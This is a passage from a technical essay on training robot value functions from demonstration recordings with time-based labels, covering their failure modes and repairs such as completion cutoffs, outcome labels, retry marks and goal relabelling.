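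Ye and colleagues conclude that labels based on time are valid only if no two moments in the recording look the same. This condition can fail even when the recording ends in success. Suppose the walker's job was to ring a bell at E and return to C. The recording A, B, C, D, E, D, C then ends with the job finished. But C looks the same before and after the bell rings, so a learner that reaches C without having rung the bell still stays there.

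### Recordings that stop early

Now take one complete recording and one that stops when the walker gets to C. C has a target of 0.81 in the complete recording and 1 in the short one, which average to 0.905. D appears only in the complete recording and has a value of 0.9. The values therefore have a local peak at C, and a learner that looks one step ahead stays there. (The training loop gives short recordings extra weight, which raises the peak to 0.929.)

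How many short recordings does it take to create a peak? Consider a state k steps from the goal, and let w be the share of its training weight that comes from recordings that stop there. Its average target is w + (1 − w)γᵏ, while the next state on the route has a value of γ^(k−1). The first number is larger if

w > (γ^(k−1) − γᵏ) / (1 − γᵏ)

For C, where k = 2, the threshold is 47%. For a state 20 steps from the goal it is only 1.5%, because the values there are all low and a single target of 1 is far above them. Long tasks are therefore much more fragile than the corridor example, at least if the recordings tend to stop in the same place, as they might if somebody cut them all to the same length.

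A learner that receives the values as shaping rewards can get past this kind of peak because the goal still has the highest value, just as it could leave B when the network overvalued B.

A recording can also stop too early even after the robot has finished moving. *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a system for managing robot data, points out that many tasks fail after the final command, when a released object slides away, a drawer rebounds or a stacked item is unstable. The system therefore waits for objects to settle before it records the final observation. Without that wait, the last frame might show a cup standing on the edge of a table, and the surrogate reward would give that frame a 1 whether or not the cup was about to fall.

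### Failed attempts

Suppose one walker falls into a pit next to B. The recording is A, B, pit, with targets of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Nobody can get out of the pit, so its true value is 0.

Complete recordings can't correct the pit's value, because no successful walker visits the pit. Even if 99 recordings in 100 succeed, the pit's only target is still 1. Complete recordings do lower the value of a state like C, which successful walkers also pass through.

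The pit's learned value of 1 is as high as the goal's and higher than that of any state on the way to the goal. At B, a learner that looks one step ahead therefore steps into the pit rather than moving to C, which has a value of only 0.81. In general, wherever a demonstrator failed before the last step, failing in the same way looks better to the learner than making progress.

Shaping doesn't help a learner that has no other reward. Falling into the pit takes two steps from A, and reaching E takes four. If the last state keeps its value, the shaping rewards total 0.9² − V(A) for the pit and 0.9⁴ − V(A) for the goal, so even a far-sighted learner prefers the pit. Quick failures also raise the values of the states before them. A's target is 0.81 in this recording, up from 0.656 in the successful one, because the method treats the fall as reaching the goal in two steps instead of four.

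Many datasets recorded from robots rather than expert demonstrators consist mostly of failures. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots run by AI agents notice and fix their own mistakes, released 3,303 simulated trajectories, of which 2,260 are failures. Each has a success label, so a researcher could exclude the failures. Applying the surrogate reward to all the trajectories would wrongly mark more than two thirds of the final states as goals.

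### Tasks without a finish

Some tasks, such as balancing a pole, walking without falling or holding a room at 20 degrees, consist of keeping things as they are, so there is no particular moment when they are complete. *RobotWorld* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that control robots, evaluates such tasks over a period of time. A drone hovering with a load must stay within four limits throughout the last two seconds. A juggling robot is evaluated on the number of successful events and on whether the object is in the air at the end.

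A recording might contain 100 nearly identical frames of an upright pole. With γ = 0.99, the targets rise from 0.37 in the first frame to 1 in the last. Because the frames look so similar, the network learns to predict the average target, about 0.63, for all of them. If the task continues indefinitely and gives a reward of 1 per step, the true value of every frame is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A constant value is harmless if the learner compares upright states only with each other. But the average depends on how long the demonstrator kept going.

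| Upright frames in the recording | Average target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.956 |
| 100 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |

The better the demonstrator is at balancing the pole, the lower the learned value of being upright. In practice, the frames are never quite identical. If the sun moves across the wall behind the pole, for example, the network can reduce its error by giving higher values to frames in which the sun has moved further.

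The problem is worse if the recording continues until the pole falls. If five frames of falling follow the 100 upright ones, the upright frames have an average target of 0.603, while the falling frames have targets of 0.961, 0.970, 0.980, 0.990 and 1. A learner that follows these values will knock the pole over as soon as it can.

### Assuming that values fall

In *Direct Value Learning*, Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag (2014) assume that a badly behaved learner moves through states of lower and lower value, the opposite of the assumption Edwards and Isbell published five years later. They argue that demonstrating good behaviour takes expertise, but demonstrating bad behaviour is often easy, for example by acting at random. They call a recording of bad behaviour a *Murphy state sequence*, after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will.

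Mayeur and colleagues' method trains a ranking algorithm to give each state in such a sequence a higher score than the state after it. If actions have predictable effects, these scores needn't match the true values, because one-step look-ahead makes the same choices with any scores that put the states in the right order. They also prove a bound for actions with slightly random effects, assuming the scores put the states in the right order. If the random part moves the next state by less than c, and the true value never changes by more than M per unit of distance, choosing by the scores instead of the true values lowers the value of the next state by at most 2Mc.

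Mayeur and colleagues tested this on a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright for 30,000 steps. The state consists of the angles of the handlebar and the bicycle and how fast each is changing. A random rider starting upright falls after about 200 steps. They started random riders in random states and recorded 20 sequences of five states each, or 100 states in total. With scores learned from these, the bicycle stayed upright for over 30,000 steps in all 100 runs.

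The learner in this test had an exact model of the bicycle and looked two steps ahead, because an action takes two steps to affect the angles. Without a model, it needed 5,000 pairs of recorded transitions to do as well. Labelling the same 100 states with the surrogate reward would have reversed their order and taught the learner to fall over. The sequences don't show which labelling is correct, but Mayeur and colleagues knew that the riders were acting at random.

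The falling assumption has exceptions too. In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth to build up enough speed to reach the top of a hill. Mayeur and colleagues started the car at the top, left it in neutral and recorded it for 1,000 steps. At moderate friction, the learner trained on this single recording reached the top in significantly fewer steps, averaged over 20 runs, than SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error.

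At low friction, SARSA did better. As Mayeur and colleagues explain, the motion is then reversible. The car loses almost no energy as it rolls down, so it has enough speed at the bottom to coast most of the way back up. A late state in the recording can be just as good as an early one. With more friction, the car really does lose ground and can't easily regain it. (When there was too much, the engine was too weak for the hill and both methods failed.)

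### When the route matters

In all the cases so far, the last frame is a poor guide to the goal. Even when it shows the goal, the surrogate reward leaves out anything that mattered along the way.

Suppose a vase stands in the corridor. One walker goes around it, through C. Another walks straight through the spot where it stands, V, and breaks it. Their recordings are A, B, C, D, E and A, B, V, D, E, and the targets are the same in both:

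| Step | Careful walker | Careless walker | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.656 |
| 2 | B | B | 0.729 |
| 3 | C | V, vase breaks | 0.81 |
| 4 | D | D, with shards on the floor | 0.9 |
| 5 | E | E, with shards on the floor | 1 |

A learner at B has no reason to prefer C, which leads around the vase, to V, where the vase breaks. If the way around takes one more step, the value of C drops to 0.729 while V stays at 0.81, so the learner breaks the vase to save a step. If the task had included a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, the value of V would be only 0.31.

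The same problem occurs when a demonstrator skips a step that a rule requires, such as unplugging an appliance before opening its case to repair it. If the omission shortens the recording by one frame, then with γ = 0.9 every earlier frame gets a target about 11% higher than it would have had with the step included.

Assuming that the goal is reached at the end means counting a detour purely as a delay, even when the detour is the purpose of the trip. Suppose a walker leaves C for a side room, S, to pick up a parcel, and then continues to E. The recording is A, B, C, S, C, D, E. S gets a target of 0.729 and D gets 0.9, so a learner at C goes straight to D without the parcel. But if the parcel and the goal are each worth 1, going through S gives a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.9⁴ = 1.556 from C, while going directly gives 0.81.

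Other tasks contain steps that look alike. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that score how far a task has advanced, gives the example of a robot picking up and placing several objects. The first and second picks can look nearly identical, even though more of the task is done by the second.

Suppose the robot puts two blocks into a box with a lid. The recording shows a block in the gripper, a closed box, a block in the gripper again and a closed box again. The average target is 0.815 for the gripper and 0.905 for the closed box. Picking up the second block would therefore lower the value, so the learner stops after the first. This recording does end at the goal, but a single image of the closed box doesn't show how many blocks are inside.

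Waiting has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues note that waiting, searching and careful alignment can produce long plateaus in progress, while finishing an important subtask can advance the task suddenly. A person making tea might stand beside the kettle for 20 frames before lifting it. If C in the corridor example is the kettle on its base and D is the kettle in the person's hand, the average target for C falls to 0.356, while D stays at 0.9. D is correctly ranked above C, but a learner that starts with cold water lifts the kettle immediately, because the images did not show the water heating during the necessary wait.

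### An ending and an interruption

Many of these errors come from treating every recording as though it ended for the same reason. An episode *terminates* if the task ends and no further reward is possible, as when the walker reaches the goal or falls into a pit. A recording is *truncated* if somebody stops it while the task could have continued. The two look the same in a video file, since in both cases there are no more frames.

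Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a learner with true rewards should treat each case. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is

- r, if the task terminates at s′
- r + γV(s′), in every other case, including when time runs out

In the second case, the learner bootstraps from the last state. Here are three ways to treat the recording that stops at C when it is combined with one complete recording.

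| What the end of the short recording stands for | Resulting value of C |
|---|---|
| The goal, with a reward of 1 | 0.905 |
| The end of the task, with no reward | 0.405 |
| An interruption | 0.81 |

Only the last is correct. With it, the short recording gives B a target of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the value of C comes from the complete recording. Counting frames back from the end can't do this, because it requires a known value at the last frame.

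Pardo and colleagues tested the effect of bootstrapping when an episode runs out of time. They first trained agents in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and stopped each episode after three moves. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, while the agent that bootstrapped learned to go for the more valuable one. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

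Some tasks have a real time limit, and the remaining time is then part of the state. If the task is to balance a pole for 100 steps, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, being upright is worth about 63 at the start and 1 in the last frame. The true values fall over the recording, while the surrogate targets rise. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent balancing a pole learned this decline if it could see how much time was left, and otherwise learned one constant value.

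A simulated hopping robot that was given a limit of 300 steps and shown the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is good behaviour for that task, but a learner trained with the surrogate reward on recordings of it, as demonstrations of hopping, would learn that falling forward is the goal.

Bootstrapping from every last frame doesn't work for video without rewards, because all the values shrink to 0 if nobody marks a goal. Someone has to mark at least some of the endings where the demonstration reaches the goal.

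### Is it good to end?

Even when an episode really terminates, ending it may be the goal or something to avoid. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in imitation methods that reward a learner for being hard to distinguish from an expert. It treats the end of an episode as a move into an *absorbing state*, which the agent can't leave. Most of these methods implicitly give that state a reward of 0.

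The value after an episode ends is 0, so whether the learner favors ending it depends on the rewards it would get by continuing. One common reward formula is always positive, so ending the episode forfeits reward, while another is always negative, so ending it avoids further penalties. The first formula therefore suits balancing tasks and the second suits reaching a goal quickly, regardless of what the expert did.

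The positive formula can reward a detour more than copying the expert. Suppose the expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The formula gives a reward of about 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and 0 for going back from 2 to 1, which the expert never did. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns a total discounted reward of 0.77. Going back to state 1 once before heading for the goal earns 1.06, because the learner collects the 0.30 twice.

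Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot without expert demonstrations, rewarding it with an untrained classifier that gave every step the same positive score. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance and beat behaviour cloning, only because staying upright let it collect more reward. Success on a balancing task is therefore weak evidence that such a method has learned anything from its demonstrations.

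They correct the bias by letting the method learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They add that state to the end of every expert and learner episode that really terminated, and leave interrupted ones alone. The last step's return becomes

r + γ · rₐ / (1 − γ)

where rₐ is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state. If experts usually finish at a goal, the classifier associates the absorbing state with experts and rewards it. If only the learner's episodes end, because it keeps falling over, the classifier associates the state with the learner and gives it a low reward.

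On two simulated robot arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, the positive formula failed completely without this correction, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the correction, the robot soon learned to imitate the demonstrators.

The surrogate reward of Edwards and Isbell is fixed in advance, regardless of how a demonstration ends. In the corridor, a reward of 1 at E has the same effect as no reward at E followed by an rₐ of 0.111 forever. That is reasonable for a walker who has reached the goal, but a demonstration gets the same reward if it ends with a fallen pole, in a pit or because somebody stopped the video halfway.

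*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the correction requires modifying the environment to add the extra states. The learner also needs a record of which episodes terminated, which a simulator can provide but an ordinary video can't. The correction only concerns what happens at the end of an episode, so it doesn't help with the vase, parcel or kettle examples.

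| Task or recording | Part of the assumption that fails | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Recording continues after success | The goal is in the last frame | Later states can outrank the goal, so the learner stops short or never starts |
| Recording stops early | The demonstrator reaches the goal | A local peak forms where the recording stopped |
| Failed attempt | The demonstrator reaches the goal | The failure is worth as much as the goal and more than the next correct step |
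| Balancing, hovering or keeping a temperature | There is a state that completes the task | Good states look worse the longer the demonstrator succeeds, and a final fall scores highest |
| Task with damage to avoid or rules to follow | Only reaching the goal matters | Careful and careless routes tie, or the careless one wins because it is shorter |
| Reward collected on the way | Only reaching the goal matters | The learner skips the detour that earned the reward |
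| Repeated steps that look alike | One image shows how much work is left | The learner stops before it has finished all the repetitions |
| Necessary waiting | One image shows how much work is left | The learner moves on too soon |

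## Can the assumption be repaired?

A little more information about each recording would prevent many of these errors. The smallest addition is a *completion cutoff*, the moment from which the task counts as done. More demanding repairs specify whether the attempt succeeded, where it went wrong, or what success looks like.

### Moving the end

*RynnValue*, the large robot model of Huang and colleagues, relies on cutoffs. It learns the *temporal distance*, which is the number of seconds left until the cutoff:

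v(t) = max(0, t_G − t)

Here t is the time of a frame and t_G is the time of the cutoff. Every frame after the cutoff has a distance of 0. The value is the negative of the distance, so it is highest when the task is complete.

Suppose the walker reaches E and then walks all the way back to A, the case in which the surrogate reward made the goal the worst state. With a cutoff at E, a state k steps from E has a distance of k on the way out and 0 on the way back, so its average is k/2. The averages from A to E are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which are half the correct values but in the right order.

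The order can still be wrong if the walker stays in one place for many frames. For example, if the walker returns only to C and stands there for ten frames, C has an average distance of 0.18 and D has 0.5, so a learner that looks one step ahead stops at C. Leaving out the frames after the cutoff would prevent this. *RynnValue* also uses several frames at once as input, which helps if an earlier one shows the finished task.

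Finding the cutoff is harder than using it. By default, Huang and colleagues use the end of the recording as the cutoff. For some data sources, they trim a fixed share or a fixed duration from the end to get closer to the first frame where the task is complete. This takes little work, but no single rule fits every recording. Trimming 20% from a corridor recording that correctly stops at E moves the cutoff to D, so D then looks as finished as E.

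They also split long recordings into subtasks, each with its own instruction and cutoff, which turned 1.67 million episodes into 3.09 million segments. This helps distinguish states that look alike. If the walker has to ring a bell at E and return to C, the picture of C is two steps from completing "ring the bell" and zero steps from completing "return to C". Splitting also helps with the detour for the parcel, because "fetch the parcel" ends in the side room. But a person or another program then has to give the instructions in the right order.

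Only three of the ten data sources had the annotations needed to split episodes, so about 85% of the original episodes stayed whole. The instructions also need checking. In four sources, Huang and colleagues discarded about 17% of the material, including recordings with placeholder text and segments in which a robot only drove up to a table.

These checks cover the instructions but don't establish whether an attempt succeeded. A cutoff only marks when the attempt finished, so if a recording ends in the pit, the pit still has a temporal distance of 0 to the goal.

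### Hiding the clock from the model

*RynnValue* sees eight frames from a recording and estimates the distance for each. If the frames were evenly spaced and in order, the correct answers would fall by the same amount each time, and the model could learn that pattern without looking at the pictures. Huang and colleagues take three measures against this:

- They pick the eight frames at irregular times.
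- They shuffle the frames in half of the training sequences. The other half run mostly forwards, with occasional steps back. The model also has to estimate the time between neighbouring frames, which is negative when the later frame comes first.
- During training, they block the connections between the estimates for different frames, so the model can't extrapolate one estimate from another.

In a tenth of the training examples, the instruction is also replaced with one from a different recording. The model is trained to predict that the instruction doesn't match, and its distance estimates for these examples don't count towards the loss.

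*RynnValue* tests its model on 976 recordings from six datasets that the model had not trained on. Each task had failed, mediocre and successful attempts, and the test measured how well the model's estimated distance at the last frame ranked them. The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. *RynnValue*'s model scored 0.704. Robometer, which also trains on comparisons of which of two recordings is better, scored 0.655, and a version of Robometer without those comparisons scored 0.292.

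| Version of *RynnValue* | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.704 |
| Without language training (descriptions, matching, success) | 0.622 |
| Without blocked connections between estimates | 0.611 |
| Without estimating the time between frames | 0.578 |
| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

The last two rows matter most because the labels and the amount of data are the same as in the complete version, but the ranking is barely better than chance. Labels taken from timestamps therefore seem to work only if the model can't recover the timestamps from the way the frames are presented.

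The lead over Robometer is less secure than the ablation results because it depends on unblocking the connections between estimates when the finished model is used. Leaving them blocked gave 0.646 in a paired comparison on 567 recordings. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that ranking recordings by the last frame can't establish whether the distances in the middle of a recording are accurate.

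The robot experiments test the middle more directly, because they use changes in value as shaping rewards. Huang and colleagues recorded about 100 successes for each of four tasks, and 12 failures in total. They trained policies either offline on these recordings or online by letting robots practise, and ran 20 test trials per task.

| Reward | Average success, offline | Average success, online |
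|---|---|---|
| Success label and *RynnValue* | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Success label and Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Success label only | 22.5% | 48.8% |

A person supplied the success labels in every row, so the learned values were never needed to determine whether the task was complete. In the online version, the final potential is 0, as Grześ recommends for a learner with a true task reward.

The values were also useful without reinforcement learning. Using *RynnValue* to choose among four candidate movements raised a fixed policy's success from 67.5% to 80.0% on two tasks. Removing poor segments with it before behaviour cloning raised average success from 35.0% to 42.5%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the filter discarded useful segments because the camera didn't show how secure the grip was.

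### Labelling the outcome

Labeling each recording as a success or failure is enough to deal with the pit. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) trains a value function on discounted success, where states in successful attempts have higher targets the closer they are to completion and states in failed attempts have a target of 0. Suppose half the walkers reach E and half fall into the pit next to B. B then has an average target of 0.365, the pit has 0 and C has 0.81, so a learner at B goes to C.

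A much larger example is RECAP, a training recipe from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it to train a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure, and the rewards follow from the label:

- 0 at the last step of a success
- −C at the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant
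- −1 at every other step

The value of a state is therefore minus the expected number of steps left, minus C times the chance of failure. With C = 50, a successful corridor recording has returns from −4 to 0, as in Du and colleagues' step count, while the failed recording A, B, pit has returns of −52, −51 and −50. If successful and failed recordings are equally common, state B has value −27, state C has value −2 and the pit has value −50.

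The constant C also determines how much reliability counts relative to speed. At C = 50, raising the chance of failure by 2 percentage points lowers the value as much as one extra step does. Amin and colleagues scale the values to between −1 and 0, using the longest episode of each task. They fit the values to whole-episode returns, an approach they call less optimal than bootstrapping methods but simple and very reliable.

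The policy doesn't follow the values directly. For each recorded action, RECAP computes an *advantage*, which compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function predicted:

A = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V(t+N) − V(t)

For one step from B, the advantage is −1 − 2 + 27 = 24 if the walker goes to C and −1 − 50 + 27 = −24 if it falls into the pit. Over N steps that stop before the episode ends, the advantage is V(t+N) − V(t) − N, which Du and colleagues use to detect when a robot falls behind schedule.

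Subtracting 1 for each step matters in failed recordings, because their returns still rise towards the end. Suppose nobody ever gets back from a ledge above the pit, so the ledge appears only in failures. The ledge has a value of −51 and the pit −50, so a learner that only compared values would jump. The advantage of jumping is −1 − 50 + 51 = 0, so RECAP treats the jump as neither better nor worse than expected and assigns the negative advantage to the step that led to the ledge.

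RECAP gives each action a text label, "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and receives the "positive" label when it runs. Failed attempts stay in the training data as examples of what "negative" means.

Amin and colleagues pretrained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then refined it with its own attempts, some of which a person interrupted to correct. This refinement more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

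An outcome label can include detailed requirements for the result. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and the shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. A label can also cover mistakes along the way, such as spilling coffee in the espresso task. Somebody labelling the corridor recordings could count a broken vase as a failure.

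These results measure the whole system, including the additional practice, so they don't show how accurate the values are. The recipe also still assumes that experts always correct well, which is how Amin and colleagues justify labeling every human correction "positive".

In *ViVa*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same method with a different scale. Their targets are costs, which fall from about 1 to 0 in a success and from about 2 to 1 in a failure. The two ranges never overlap, so every moment in a failed recording has a worse target than any moment in a successful one. However, they divide by the length of each recording, so quick and slow successes start at nearly the same number. Their value model, which also predicts the robot's future joint positions, led to an average success rate of 80% on three tasks.

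Recordings with outcome labels still need a cutoff. Without one, if a successful recording runs on after the task is complete, the last frame still has the best value. The labeller also has to distinguish failures from interruptions. Otherwise, a recording that somebody stopped at C would give C a return of −50, although the goal is two steps away.

### Letting the values fall

Successful recordings contain mistakes too. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, misses, draws back, grasps it and lifts it. If each step is labeled with the fraction of the recording that has passed, the five steps get 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The miss gets a higher label than the reach, even though the robot has to undo the miss.

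Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask a person to mark one frame for each retry, the moment at which the correction starts. They assume that the value drops before that frame and recovers afterwards. Training uses pairs of moments from around the mark and penalises the network by

−w · log σ((V₊ − V₋) / T)

where V₊ is the value of the moment that should be higher, V₋ is the value of the other, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T sets how sharp the comparison is. The weight w shrinks with distance from the mark, because nobody knows exactly where a mistake begins. Away from retries, the network still learns the fraction of the recording that has passed.

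They trained the method on 30 annotated recordings for each of four real-robot tasks. They then measured, on held-out recordings, whether the moments before a mistake had higher values than the retry itself. The method scored 0.740, compared with 0.086 for Robometer and 0.296 for a value function trained in the style of RECAP. This was expected, because only the first method was trained on retry marks, and the measure tests the order that those marks define.

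The policies trained with these values are better evidence. Qin and colleagues used the values to weight recorded actions for behaviour cloning, giving more weight to those that raised the value. Over 20 trials per task, average success was 41% with equal weights, 63% with RECAP-style values and 80% with retry-trained values. The retry-trained values also gave known bad actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the RECAP-style values.

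A simpler approach is to add a dip to the progress labels around each retry. When Qin and colleagues tried this, the score for recognising the drop fell from 0.740 to 0.486, possibly because a dip needs a specific depth and width, which nobody knows, whereas a comparison needs only an order. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold when a correction fails or when a person retries to explore.

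*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a *world model*, a network trained to predict how a scene will change. According to Liang and colleagues, the training labels come from chunks of recordings whose frames are kept, repeated or reversed. The labels can therefore stay flat or fall without anyone annotating a mistake. Like rewinding, reversing adds no new states. Repeating frames causes a different problem in the example of the person waiting beside a kettle, because a real wait has rising labels while a repeated frame that looks the same has flat ones.

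Wang and colleagues also assembled 800 imperfect recordings from several kinds of robot, with frame-by-frame human labels. They report that their model performs best on this set and improves policies in simulation and on real robots.

### Dividing the task into stages

The fraction of time that has passed depends on how long each part of the task took. Suppose a robot has to walk to a table and pick up a box. In one recording it reaches the table after 2 of 10 frames, and in another, where it started further away, after 6 of 10. The robot is at the same point in the task in both recordings, but the labels are 0.2 and 0.6.

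SARM (stage-aware reward modelling, 2025) divides the task into stages instead. *WEVO* (2026), a study of robots that both move around and handle objects, uses SARM with one movement stage and one handling stage. Each milestone has a fixed progress value, and progress rises linearly between milestones. If reaching the table counts as 0.5, both recordings are labelled 0.5 when the robot reaches it.

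For failed attempts, *WEVO* follows a later version, SARM2, in which progress rises to the stage the robot reached and drops to 0 at the annotated failure. This locates the failure more precisely than an outcome label for the whole recording. If the walker falls into the pit after B, only the pit gets 0, and A and B keep their progress values.

Stages can also count a detour as progress, since picking up the parcel can be its own milestone. But the model still has to recognise the current stage. The model in *WEVO* sees the last 16 frames at 10 frames per second, or 1.6 seconds. That is too short to show how long a kettle has been heating, so the model would need a visible cue such as steam. Somebody also has to define the stages, and *WEVO* trains a separate model for each task.

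### Choosing the goal later

Another option is to drop the assumption that the last frame is special. *Goal relabelling* treats any later frame of a recording as a possible goal and learns a value V(s, g) for reaching goal g from state s. The recording A, B, C, D, E then contains ten pairs, each made of a state and a later goal. C is worth 0.9 if the goal is D and 0.81 if the goal is E.

This makes failed recordings harmless. In A, B, pit, the value of B for the goal "pit" is 0.9, which is correct, because the pit really is one step away. Nothing in the training data implies that anyone wanted to be there. Recordings that stop early or run on are also useful, because each contains true information about how to get from one state to another. (If a recording visits a goal twice, the first arrival should count. In A, B, C, D, E, D, C, averaging both arrivals at C would lower A's value for that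 goal from 0.81 to 0.671.)

Ghosh and colleagues use this kind of relabelling to learn from recordings with unknown intentions. VIP (2022) is a well-known version for images. Liang and colleagues group it with methods that measure progress by comparing a frame with a goal in a learned representation.

Someone still has to supply the missing information by giving the robot a goal when it is put to work. One picture may not be enough, because a picture of a folded shirt, for example, also shows a table and a lamp that have nothing to do with the task.

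Several examples of the finished task can narrow down the goal. Twenty pictures of folded shirts on different tables have the folded shirts in common. The person providing them doesn't have to demonstrate folding, and no recording has to end in success. VICE (2018) is an early method of this kind, and *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) learns values directly from success examples.

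Such examples let us give a reward of 1 to the first state that matches them and compute all other values backwards from there. In the corridor, pictures of E give D a value of 0.9 and C a value of 0.81, wherever the recordings end. The pit gets 0 because no success follows it. A side room that looks like E would still be a problem, because it would also match the pictures.

### Tasks that no ending can describe

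Balancing a pole is difficult for all methods that work backwards from an ending. If the last frame has the value x, a frame k steps earlier has the value γᵏx, so the values can be constant only if x is 0. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, every upright frame should be worth 100. Even if the last frame has that value, the frame 50 steps earlier gets only 60.5. The missing 39.5 is the reward for keeping the pole up during those 50 steps.

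Moving the cutoff doesn't help either. If the task counts as complete when the pole first stands upright, every later frame has a temporal distance of 0, including frames in which the pole falls over again. Success examples can work here, but only if every frame that matches them earns a reward, not just the first.

Tasks in which a single lapse, such as a fall, ends the attempt are an exception. If a fall gets a reward of −1 and everything else gets 0, a frame k steps before a fall is worth −γᵏ. This labels the ending as something to avoid, much as Mayeur and colleagues did with their falling bicycle. It doesn't work for a room that should stay at 20 degrees, because the temperature can climb to 25 and return to 20 before the recording stops, and the ending looks the same as if it had never changed.

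Rules about the route have a similar problem. Suppose a repairer starts at A, either unplugs an appliance (U) or leaves it plugged in (B), and then continues through C, D and E, which look the same in both cases. If only the last frame counts, U and B both have a value of 0.729.

Suppose a person watches both recordings in full and labels the first a success, worth 1, and the second a failure, worth 0. Averaging whole recordings gives U a value of 0.729, B a value of 0 and C a value of 0.405, so a learner at A correctly chooses to unplug the appliance. TD(0), which works one step at a time, gives U and B the same value, 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.365, because both lead to C, so the difference between the labels is lost.

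Even the whole-recording values mislead a learner that copies actions according to their one-step advantage. Continuing from U to C has an advantage of 0.365 − 0.729 = −0.365, while continuing from B to C has +0.365. The learner would therefore favour continuing the repair when the appliance is still plugged in. This happens because the picture of C doesn't show whether anyone pulled the plug. Either the value function must include a memory of that step, or a separate penalty must apply at the moment somebody breaks the rule.

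Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using temporal distance roughly amounts to assuming that faster is better, and suggest adding costs for energy, safety or precision. These costs can't be obtained from timestamps, so they would have to come from another source.

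## Do the learned values track the task or only elapsed time?

A program could ignore the pictures and output the fraction of the recording that has passed. For the corridor recording A, B, C, D, E, it would output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which puts the states in the right order. It would do equally well on any demonstration that makes steady progress and ends at the goal, because elapsed time and the state of the task advance together. If the walker turned round at C and went back to its starting point, A, the program's output would still rise to 1.

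Labels counted from the end of a recording measure time, so they confound task progress with elapsed time. As with the rising curves on the pouring videos, successful demonstrations can't show whether a network has learned what progress looks like or something else that changes steadily during a video.

### The case for time labels

Robots can learn from rewards based on time labels, which is good evidence that the labels teach something about the task. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames from expert videos without actions. For frames number u and v in a video of T frames, the network learns to predict

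d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In the corridor, going from B to D gives 0.5, and the reverse gives −0.5. The backward pairs serve as examples of lost progress, so nobody has to film failures. Liu and colleagues also sample short gaps more often than long ones, because the robot's reward for each step is the predicted distance between two neighbouring frames.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 100 expert videos per task. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. On nine tasks it also did better than a robot trained with Meta-World's hand-made dense reward, which researchers often treat as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues think the hand-made rewards give too little guidance before the gripper touches anything.

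Values that tracked only elapsed time could not have produced these results. Elapsed time rises by the same amount whatever the robot does, so a reward based on it would favour no action over any other. TimeRewarder's network also receives only two frames at a time, without frame numbers.

However, the robot received a separate signal when it succeeded, so the learned reward only had to guide it toward success. Liu and colleagues also trained robots to push a cube in another simulator using only the learned rewards, and TimeRewarder again performed strongly.

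Two failed attempts show the values more directly. In one, the robot mimes opening a window without touching the handle. VIP and *Rank2Reward* scored this too favorably because it resembled a real attempt, while TimeRewarder's scores rose only when the robot actually engaged with the window. In the other, the robot grasps a basketball but never lifts it, and TimeRewarder gave it partial credit. These examples are hand-picked, but a test without backward pairs supports them. Performance dropped sharply on the basketball task and on a task where the robot pushes a kettle with a stick, and failed grasps are common in both.

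The method can also use videos of people. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 human videos with one video from the simulator. Either source alone led to low success rates, but together they worked much better. With 100 simulator videos, adding the human ones did little more than speed up learning slightly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that back-and-forth motion is a problem, because a network given single frames averages over repeated visits to the same position. They suggest using several past frames as input to tell the visits apart. But those frames can also reveal how much time has passed, which is why *RynnValue* needed to hide elapsed time.

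### A score that a clock can max out

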